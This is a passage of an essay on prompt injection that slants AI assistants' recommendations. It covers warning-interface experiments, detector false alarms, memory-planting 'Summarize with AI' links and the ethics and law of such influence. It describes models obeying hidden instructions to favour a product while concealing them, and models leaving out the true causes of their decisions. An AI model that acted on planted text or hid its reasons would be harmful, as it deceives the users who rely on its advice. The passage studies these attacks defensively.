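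After the model's third reply, DISARM showed a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. It also put a tag under every reply that used a manipulative tactic. Users who opened a tagged reply saw the relevant phrase highlighted, along with the tactic's name, how it might influence them and what hidden aim it might serve.

Before and after the conversation, participants rated their agreement with a statement the model was promoting. On a 0–100 scale, agreement rose by an average of 15.3 points without DISARM and 3.3 points with it, a reduction of 78%. After adjustment for differences between topics, the gap was 12.1 points (95% interval 7.9 to 16.3).

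DISARM also made people more suspicious. They rated the advice's bias at 5.6 out of 7, compared with 4.3 in the ordinary chat window. Their trust in the chatbot's good intentions was 0.84 standard deviations lower, but their intention to act on its advice was only 0.52 lower. Some people evidently distrusted the chatbot and still planned to follow some of its advice.

Most people who used DISARM didn't confront the chatbot. Of the 1,927 messages they sent, only 4.6% challenged its motives, while 40.5% continued the conversation without resistance. People may be able to discount advice without arguing about it, so a polite conversation isn't good evidence that a warning failed.

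The reduction in belief change may be somewhat exaggerated. DISARM told participants that the advice was manipulative, which made the purpose of the study fairly obvious, and some may have been reluctant to admit that they agreed with the advice. Participants also made no actual choice.

A bigger limitation is that DISARM didn't have to detect manipulation. Before each reply, the manipulative model chose a tactic and a hidden aim, and the interface displayed both. A real warning system would have to infer them from only the text of the conversation, or perhaps the material the model had read.

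Smith and colleagues tried to replace the plan with a language model that identified tactics from the text. They compared its labels with those of two human reviewers on 100 replies, using Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The reviewers agreed with each other only moderately, with kappas from 0.35 to 0.49. The language model's kappas were between 0.01 and 0.11, so its labels were almost useless. The 78% reduction therefore shows what warnings could do if a system already had information about the chatbot's intentions, which no existing product has for text injected by an outsider.

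### What false alarms cost

The detector in the AI Watchdog experiment judged replies by their text and made many mistakes. In the group with dismissable warnings, it caught an average of 8.7 of the 10 scripted manipulations but also raised 4.1 false alarms on the 18 other replies, so nearly a third of its warnings were false. Human reviewers found manipulation in only 2% of the supposedly neutral replies, so most of these false alarms were probably errors.

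The proportion would be much worse in ordinary use, where manipulation is presumably rarer than 10 replies in 28. Suppose that one reply in a hundred is slanted and that the detector keeps the same rates, catching 87% of slanted replies and wrongly flagging 23% of the others. Then:

P(slanted, given a warning) = (0.01 × 0.87) / (0.01 × 0.87 + 0.99 × 0.23) ≈ 0.04

Nearly one reply in four would trigger a warning, and about 24 in every 25 warnings would be false, so people would soon learn to ignore them. Both research teams cite evidence that security warnings lose their effect with repetition, and most of the 12 people who tried an early version of DISARM wanted to carry on without repeated interruptions.

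People who do believe a false alarm may reject good advice. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite a study of wearable fact-checkers in which incorrect alerts led people away from accurate information. In the DISARM experiment, both groups trusted AI assistants in general less by the end, after the researchers had told everyone about the manipulation. The belief that assistants have users' interests at heart fell further among people who had seen the warnings. Such distrust is a reasonable response to a manipulative chatbot, but it could lead people to discount honest advice from another one.

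Warnings can therefore reduce steering, but these experiments don't show whether they help people tell slanted advice from honest advice, because every participant in both experiments talked to a manipulative chatbot. To test this, researchers would need to show the same warning system to people using an honest chatbot as well. A useful system should make people much less likely to follow slanted advice but hardly change how often they follow honest advice.

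### A calm recommendation

AI Watchdog's detector also had a fairly easy task. The researchers told GPT-4o to write several sentences about the favoured hotel and exactly one about its rival, and they told the detector to look for that sort of imbalance. Calculated from the averages for the dismissable group, the detector's kappa against the script is about 0.6, far above that of the classifier Smith and colleagues tried. This may be partly because the manipulation was more obvious.

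A planted preference needn't produce any manipulative wording. The assistant could give every grinder two fair sentences, mention a drawback of each and still conclude that the Tarn is the best choice. *Advising or Convincing?* (2026) gives similar examples, although the preference there is the model's own. The model gives people on opposite sides of a question the same even-handed framing, and its advice moves both towards its own position without saying it disagrees with them. A detector that looks for flattery, guilt or false urgency would find nothing in such answers. In the Google DeepMind studies, too, counts of manipulative cues were a poor guide to how far people's views changed.

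Making the detector more sensitive to favourable wording wouldn't solve this, because an honest adviser also describes the better product more favourably. The same recommendation could be honest in one conversation and slanted in another. It is slanted if the model would have recommended something else without the planted text, and the reply alone can't show that.

Checking the model's input avoids this difficulty, because a command in a file is visible there even when the answer is calm. Google says Gemini checks the files a user refers to for suspicious links or prompts before processing the request. If it excludes only some of the material, it shows the message "Some content was excluded for security reasons". Google (2025) describes a yellow banner that appears in Google Docs when Gemini has withheld a summary because of suspicious content.

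These notices appear before the user relies on the answer, but their standard wording doesn't name the product that the planted text promoted. Input filters can also miss planted text that doesn't look like a command. GPT-5.4 mini missed most of the polite requests and false claims in the poisoned emails. If a filter missed the request to recommend the Tarn, Priya would see no notice.

### Asking the assistant why

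Asking the assistant why it recommends something, as users are commonly advised to do, is an unreliable check because the model writes its explanation from the same contaminated context that produced the recommendation. The blog post can influence both, and so can the model's own earlier praise of the Tarn.

A chatbot's explanation can sound convincing even when the product doesn't exist. For example, ChatGPT invented its reasons for preferring Xiangyu's Shoes. The real reason was that a web page contained instructions to prefer the brand and not to mention those instructions.

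Models can leave out the real cause of a decision without any such instruction. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) looked for factors that changed a model's decisions but didn't appear in its written reasoning. The researchers varied the input, for example by changing an applicant's gender, and compared the resulting decisions. Across seven models and three types of decision, they found unmentioned effects of gender, race, Spanish fluency and how formally someone wrote. These biases presumably came from training rather than planted text, and the models wrote their reasoning before deciding, not in answer to a later question. Still, a user who only asks for reasons can't make the comparison that revealed these biases.

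Asking the chatbot to explain its recommendation could even make it more persuasive. In the experiment with simulated shoppers, the seller's product sold much better when the assistant gave reasons that suited the customer, and asking for an explanation gives it a chance to offer more of them. Challenging the chatbot may not help much either. Among people who used DISARM, those who questioned the chatbot's motives more often weren't reliably less likely to move towards its aim, although this is only a correlation.

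The question is more useful if the user can check the answer. If the assistant cites a blog post about descaling as the source of its recommendation, Priya can open the post and see that the Tarn's maker published it. She should ask for sources and facts she can verify elsewhere, and treat the assistant's own explanation for the recommendation as weak evidence.

Users can also change the task they give the model. Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, tested requests that users could add to a question about flights. The system prompt told each model to favour sponsored airlines, and the model chose between a sponsored flight costing $1,200 to $1,500 and an unsponsored one costing $500 to $700. The table shows how often the models recommended the sponsored flight.

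| What the user added | Ten open models | GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Ignore instructions to favour sponsors | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest acceptable flight | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| Make a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable flight | 1.0% | 0% |

The last request included both a request for a table and an instruction to pick the cheapest acceptable flight. That clear criterion probably mattered more than the table, although the paper's title mostly credits the table. On the open models, the instruction worked almost as well by itself. The researchers didn't test a request for a table alone.

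Flights also suit this method because the model had accurate prices and the sponsored flight cost about twice as much. Priya may care more about how evenly a grinder works than about its price, and the planted page might supply false information for the table. The slant in this test came from the operator, and nobody has shown that the same request works against text on a web page.

A table would at least give Priya separate claims to check. She could also ask again in a new session with memory turned off, without mentioning the Tarn, although a new search might find the same post.

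## How injected influence differs from ordinary persuasion

Few people would object if a salesperson in a kitchen shop talked Priya into buying a Tarn grinder, but many would say someone had manipulated her if a planted note got her chatbot to recommend the same grinder. The experiments on shopping and finance can't settle whether this is manipulation, because they measure how much people's choices change, and an honest argument can change a choice as much as a trick can.

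Suppose Priya clicks a "Summarize with AI" button on the website of the company that makes the Tarn, a coffee grinder. The link gets her assistant to save a note that the company is a trusted source on coffee equipment. A month later, she asks which grinder to buy, and the assistant recommends the Tarn because of the note. It gives true reasons but doesn't mention the note. This example assumes that the note affects the recommendation, because Microsoft's evidence on these buttons covers only attempts at such influence.

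### What counts as manipulation

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) treats manipulation as hidden influence, meaning influence that the target isn't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. The note seems to fit, because Priya knows that the assistant is influencing her but not that the grinder's maker is. Whether she could easily find out is arguable. She could have read the request in the message that her click sent, and she might find the note among her saved memories, but the answer gives her no reason to check either.

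Critics of this account object that nobody sees everything that influences them. For example, a government that puts frightening pictures on cigarette packets doesn't explain the psychology of fear to smokers. Defenders reply that people need only a roughly correct idea of who is influencing them and why. Smokers can tell that health officials want them to quit. If the alcohol industry had secretly paid for the pictures to get smokers to drink instead, smokers would be wrong about who was influencing them and why, and they could reasonably feel manipulated. Priya is similarly wrong to think that the assistant simply picked the best grinder for her.

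Manipulation isn't always hidden. The philosopher Robert Noggle points out in his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026), that nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure are hard to miss, yet people commonly call them manipulative. He groups the main theories by whether they treat manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure.

In the strict sense, only influences like hypnosis or subliminal advertising would bypass reason, if they worked as well as people imagine. The note doesn't bypass Priya's reason, because she reads the assistant's reasons and weighs them. In a looser sense, manipulation interferes with how someone responds to reasons. Moti Gorin describes it as influence that deliberately fails to track reasons, and Massimo Renzo as exploiting a person's ability to reason to undermine that ability.

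The looser version fits the note well. If the note is strong enough, the assistant will recommend the Tarn whether or not it suits Priya, but she will still treat the recommendation as evidence that it does. She may reason faultlessly and still end up with the company's product.

On the trickery account, a manipulator gets someone to adopt a faulty belief, an inappropriate emotion or a misplaced focus of attention. Philosophers disagree about whether the belief has to be false or whether the manipulator only has to think it is. So if the company that makes the Tarn sincerely considers it the best grinder, the company may not be tricking Priya about the grinder. It is still tricking her about the adviser, because the company knows that it was the source of the claim that it is trustworthy.

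Pressure fits this case least well. Priya faces no penalty for choosing another grinder, and the assistant won't respond with displeasure if she does. A model might add some pressure on its own, such as a false deadline, but the note can influence her without it.

The influence also goes through an intermediary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a similar case from Joel Rudinow, in which a man pretends to be suicidal so that a police officer will take him to a psychiatric ward. The psychiatrist sees through the act, but hospital rules force her to admit him at the officer's request. Priya's assistant passes on the company's claim much as the officer passes on the man's. Unlike the psychiatrist, Priya doesn't know that anyone is using the intermediary to reach her.

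It is unclear whether a language model can intend to manipulate anyone, but a company wrote this request. The company may have wanted only more citations and never thought about grinder recommendations. Marcia Baron argues that wanting a result and being reckless about how to get it can be enough for manipulation. Michael Klenk's account requires only that someone influences people without caring whether the method shows them good reasons. The Tarn's maker would meet that standard, since it knows nothing about what Priya needs, though a lot of ordinary advertising probably would too.

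An attempt also has to succeed to count as manipulation, because "manipulate", like "deceive" but unlike "lie", implies an effect on the other person. If the assistant had ignored the note, the company would have tried to manipulate Priya but failed.

### How people respond to persuasion they recognise

*The Persuasion Knowledge Model* (Friestad and Wright, 1994) describes how people learn about marketers' goals and tactics and use this knowledge to cope with persuasion. According to *The Washing Knowledge Model* (Nielsen, Bellger and Siems), shoppers draw on knowledge of the topic, of persuasion and of the persuader. In the kitchen shop, Priya may know something about grinders, expect to hear about the expensive one first, and guess that the salesperson earns commission.

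In the original model, she can use her knowledge of persuasion only if she recognises an attempt to persuade her. *Strategies and motives for resistance to persuasion* explains that this recognition can change what a message means. A compliment on her taste in coffee, for example, becomes a sales technique. Nielsen and colleagues cite a 2000 study by Campbell and Kirmani, which found that people in sales conversations were less likely to use their knowledge of persuasion when the seller's motives were hidden and the situation was mentally demanding. Comparing pensions is more demanding than choosing a grinder, so a note that promoted a financial firm might meet even less resistance.

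The model also explains why a label might help. According to *This is Advertising! Effects of Disclosing Television Brand Placement on Adolescents*, a label could let people prepare counterarguments, and it may also annoy them enough that they want to resist.

But people don't always discount a message once they see who is behind it, because they may decide that the seller has a point. In *Beyond Skepticism*, Isaac and Grayson (2017) showed that thinking about persuasion can make people rate a seller more favourably when the tactic is credible. In the e-book experiment, sponsored choices were only slightly less common with "Sponsored" labels, and the difference was statistically uncertain. So although the note deprives Priya of the chance to decide how much to discount the advice, we can't assume that she would have rejected it.

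Someone who doesn't notice a particular persuasion attempt may still have a general view of the medium. Nielsen and colleagues describe a 2025 extension of the model by Isaac and Calder, in which people's broad beliefs about how media work shape their response to hidden marketing. If Priya distrusted chatbots in general, she would doubt every grinder the assistant recommended, including those no injected prompt had promoted, but her distrust wouldn't lead her to suspect the Tarn's maker.

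This research covers only the last step, how people react to a message. It mostly concerns human sellers and conventional marketing, so applying it to planted notes is an extrapolation.

### The note beside three familiar kinds of marketing

The table compares the note with a salesperson, a labelled advert and a web page that its owner has optimised to rank highly in search results.

| | Salesperson | Labelled advert | Search-optimised page | Saved note |
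|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the company's message | Priya | Priya and many others | A search engine, then Priya | The assistant |
| Can she see the source? | Yes | Yes, if she notices the label | She can see whose site it is, but not why it ranks highly | Only if she checks her saved memories |
| Whose interests the adviser seems to serve | The shop's | The advertiser's | The site owner's, unless it poses as an independent review | Priya's |
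| Can she answer back? | Yes | Usually not | No, but she can open other results | Yes, but the note can shape the reply |
| How long one act can keep working | One conversation | As long as the advert runs | Until the ranking changes | Until she deletes the note or the assistant stops using it |

Of the ordinary forms of persuasion, a search-optimised page is the most similar to an injected note, because its owner also writes partly for software and reaches the shopper through that software. But a results page lists rivals next to the Tarn, and Priya can see from the web address that she is reading the manufacturer's site. With the injected note, she gets one recommendation in the assistant's own words. The difference is smaller when a search engine summarises pages instead of listing them.

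Shoppers can normally protect themselves by answering back. If Priya tells a salesperson that her kitchen is tiny, the salesperson may suggest something smaller or at least have to admit that the Tarn is bulky. An assistant with a planted note may instead use what she says to make a better argument for the Tarn. An advert for a large audience can't adapt to her in this way, and such tailoring greatly increased sales in the experiment with simulated shoppers.

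The last row gives upper limits, since a saved note often has no effect on later answers. Still, the note could affect several purchases after one click, while a salesperson has to start again with each customer and an advertiser has to keep paying.

### Whether it is any worse than advertising

One defence of the note is that plenty of accepted marketing is covert too. Film studios, for example, don't disclose a paid product placement during the scene. Philosophers have debated for decades whether advertising is manipulative. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the economist John Kenneth Galbraith called advertising "the manipulation of consumer desire" in 1958, and Tom Beauchamp and Roger Crisp later argued that adverts which don't inform can be manipulative. But Robert Arrington argued that advertising very seldom manipulates people, and Michael Phillips collected evidence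 that its critics vastly overestimate its power. A defender could add that no assistant is neutral, since models may pick up brand preferences in training.

The comparison works best for marketing that hides its source, such as a glowing review by a blogger who doesn't disclose a payment. But many people object to that too, so the comparison makes the note look like hidden advertising rather than something harmless. The argument about neutrality is weaker. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers a similar argument with the example of a crowded train, where passengers can't avoid bumping into each other, but this doesn't entitle one of them to bump a rival for a job out of the door just as it closes. Similarly, a model's accidental preference for some brand doesn't entitle a company to add another preference on purpose.

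The true reasons in the assistant's answer are a better defence. The Tarn may grind evenly and fit in a small kitchen, and giving someone true and relevant reasons is usually a respectful way to change their mind. But the answer can mislead Priya without saying anything false, because it leaves out other grinders, one of which might do the same for half the price. A salesperson would leave them out too, but Priya would expect that and could visit another shop. She asked the assistant because she wanted the grinders compared.

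Priya may also be happy with her Tarn. Most of the people who kept their e-book at first kept it again after learning which books were sponsored. If the buyer is content, it is fair to ask what the objection is. Sarah Buss argues that manipulation still leaves people to make their own choices, and that an autonomous person wouldn't reject all of it, since courtship often involves some. Sophie Gibert argues that manipulation is wrong only when it violates some other right. On her view, an objection to the note would have to identify that right, which might be a right not to be deceived or a right to control what one's own assistant remembers.

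However, most people think that manipulating someone for their own good still needs a justification, which suggests that harm isn't the only thing wrong with it. Susser and colleagues consider the damage to a person's autonomy deeper than the damage to their finances. Priya's contentment is also weak evidence that she wasn't harmed, because she doesn't know what she would have bought otherwise. Unlike the people in the e-book experiment, she will probably never get an explanation.

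I think the note differs from ordinary marketing mainly in using trust that the assistant earned. Priya listens to her assistant because it has given her good advice on other things for months. The Tarn's maker did nothing to earn that trust, and if the grinder turns out to be a poor choice, she may blame the assistant. Patricia Greenspan suggests that when manipulation is wrong, it is because it violates the terms of a relationship. Priya can accept a one-sided pitch from a salesperson, but an adviser who gave her one would be letting her down, because the terms of the two relationships differ.

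### When the operator does the promoting

If the assistant's operator had taken money to promote the Tarn, Priya might have received the same answer, but the company she relied on would have betrayed her. Instead, an outsider used the note to mislead her and misused the operator's product in doing so.

The remedies differ too. A duty to disclose would address an operator's own promotions, since the operator knows about them and can label them. It would do little about an outsider's note, because the operator can't label a note it hasn't detected, so better security is needed instead.

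An operator's slant isn't always hidden. On the Tarn's own website, Priya would expect a chatbot to favour the Tarn, and she could apply what she knows about selling to its answers. She would have less reason to suspect a custom assistant like SmartShoes, and even less to suspect a general assistant she pays for.

### The EU's ban on manipulative AI

Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(a) of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act has prohibited marketing, putting into service or using an AI system that deploys subliminal techniques or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". The ban applies only if the technique materially distorts people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. *Prohibited practices*, guidance from the German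 regulator Bundesnetzagentur, stresses that all of these conditions must be met.

Buying a slightly worse coffee grinder is almost certainly not significant harm. Putting savings into a bad investment because of an injected note might be. It is less clear whether small losses to thousands of people would count. The Act mentions harm to a group, so a lawyer could argue that the losses add up. Akbulut and colleagues make a similar point about harm to society, but they use it to justify measuring effects below the Act's threshold, not to interpret the law.

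The condition about a different decision resembles the steering effect, but an experiment can only estimate how many people decided differently because of a slanted answer, and can't show that Priya was one of them.

Whether the ban applies to someone depends on their role. The *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, adopted in February 2025, concentrate on providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and supplies it under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority, which means taking responsibility for the decision to deploy it and for how it is used. People who use an assistant for personal, non-professional purposes aren't deployers, so Priya has no duties under the ban.

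The Tarn's maker seems to be neither a provider nor a deployer, since it didn't develop Priya's assistant and has taken no responsibility for deploying it. The ban could still apply, because Article 5 prohibits the "use" of a system without specifying by whom. The European Commission's guidelines interpret "use" to include any misuse, whether or not the provider could have foreseen it. A company that gets a stranger's assistant to advertise for it is arguably misusing the assistant. But the guidelines hold providers and deployers responsible, so the ban probably doesn't cover an outsider. The European Audiovisual Observatory's *Prohibited AI practices* also notes that the guidelines aren't binding.

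The EU AI Act's ban on manipulative techniques can clearly apply to a company that slants its own assistant, if the harm is serious enough. It is less clear whether a provider is liable for a note that someone else planted. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the ban applies even when nobody intended to manipulate. The Act does cover a system's effect as well as its objective, but the techniques must be purposefully manipulative or deceptive, and an assistant that only acts on a planted note may not qualify.

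The European Commission also expects providers to keep monitoring their systems, and says responsibilities should reflect who can best take preventive measures. A provider that knew about memory-planting links and did nothing would presumably be in a weaker position than one that tried to block them.

### Rules on hidden advertising

Older consumer laws fit the grinder case better because they don't require significant harm. The EU's 2005 Unfair Commercial Practices Directive covers businesses that promote products to consumers, whether or not they run an AI system. It treats a practice as misleading if the business hides its commercial intent and this is likely to lead the average consumer to a purchase they wouldn't otherwise make. The Tarn's maker is a business that uses its button to promote a product, and the assistant's answer gives no sign of the company's involvement. The directive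 therefore seems to cover the maker, even though it is an outsider to the AI system.

The directive's list of practices that are unfair in all circumstances fits this case less well. It includes paid promotion disguised as editorial content and undisclosed payment for a higher place in search results. Either might cover an operator that takes money to recommend the Tarn, but the company that planted the note paid nobody. An entry on businesses that create a false impression that they aren't acting as businesses comes closer. The directive protects only consumers, so an office manager who bought 50 grinders on the assistant's advice would need to rely on other laws.

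In the US, Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits unfair or deceptive practices in commerce, and it isn't limited to companies that run AI systems. In a 2015 policy statement on adverts that look like something else, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said an advert can be deceptive if it misleads reasonable consumers about its nature or source, even when its claims about the product are true. So giving true reasons would be no defence if Priya took the company's promotion for independent advice.

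The FTC's guides on endorsements call for disclosure of connections between an endorser and a seller that consumers wouldn't expect, such as payment. This suits an operator that accepts money for recommendations, but it fits the note poorly because the assistant's operator has no connection with the Tarn's maker to disclose.

Both sets of rules developed around messages to people. The Tarn's maker sent its text to a model, which then wrote the recommendation, and the company could say it had only asked the assistant to remember it. A court would have to decide whether the company was responsible for what the model wrote. A regulator would also have to identify the company, which should be fairly easy when the text is in a link on the company's own website but much harder when it is in an anonymous comment praising the Tarn.

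Consumer law also rarely covers outsiders who aren't selling anything. If a campaigner planted a political claim in people's assistants, advertising rules for businesses wouldn't normally apply. The AI Act probably wouldn't apply to the campaigner either, if it covers only providers and deployers. Laws on elections or computer misuse might, depending on the country and how the campaigner injected the text.
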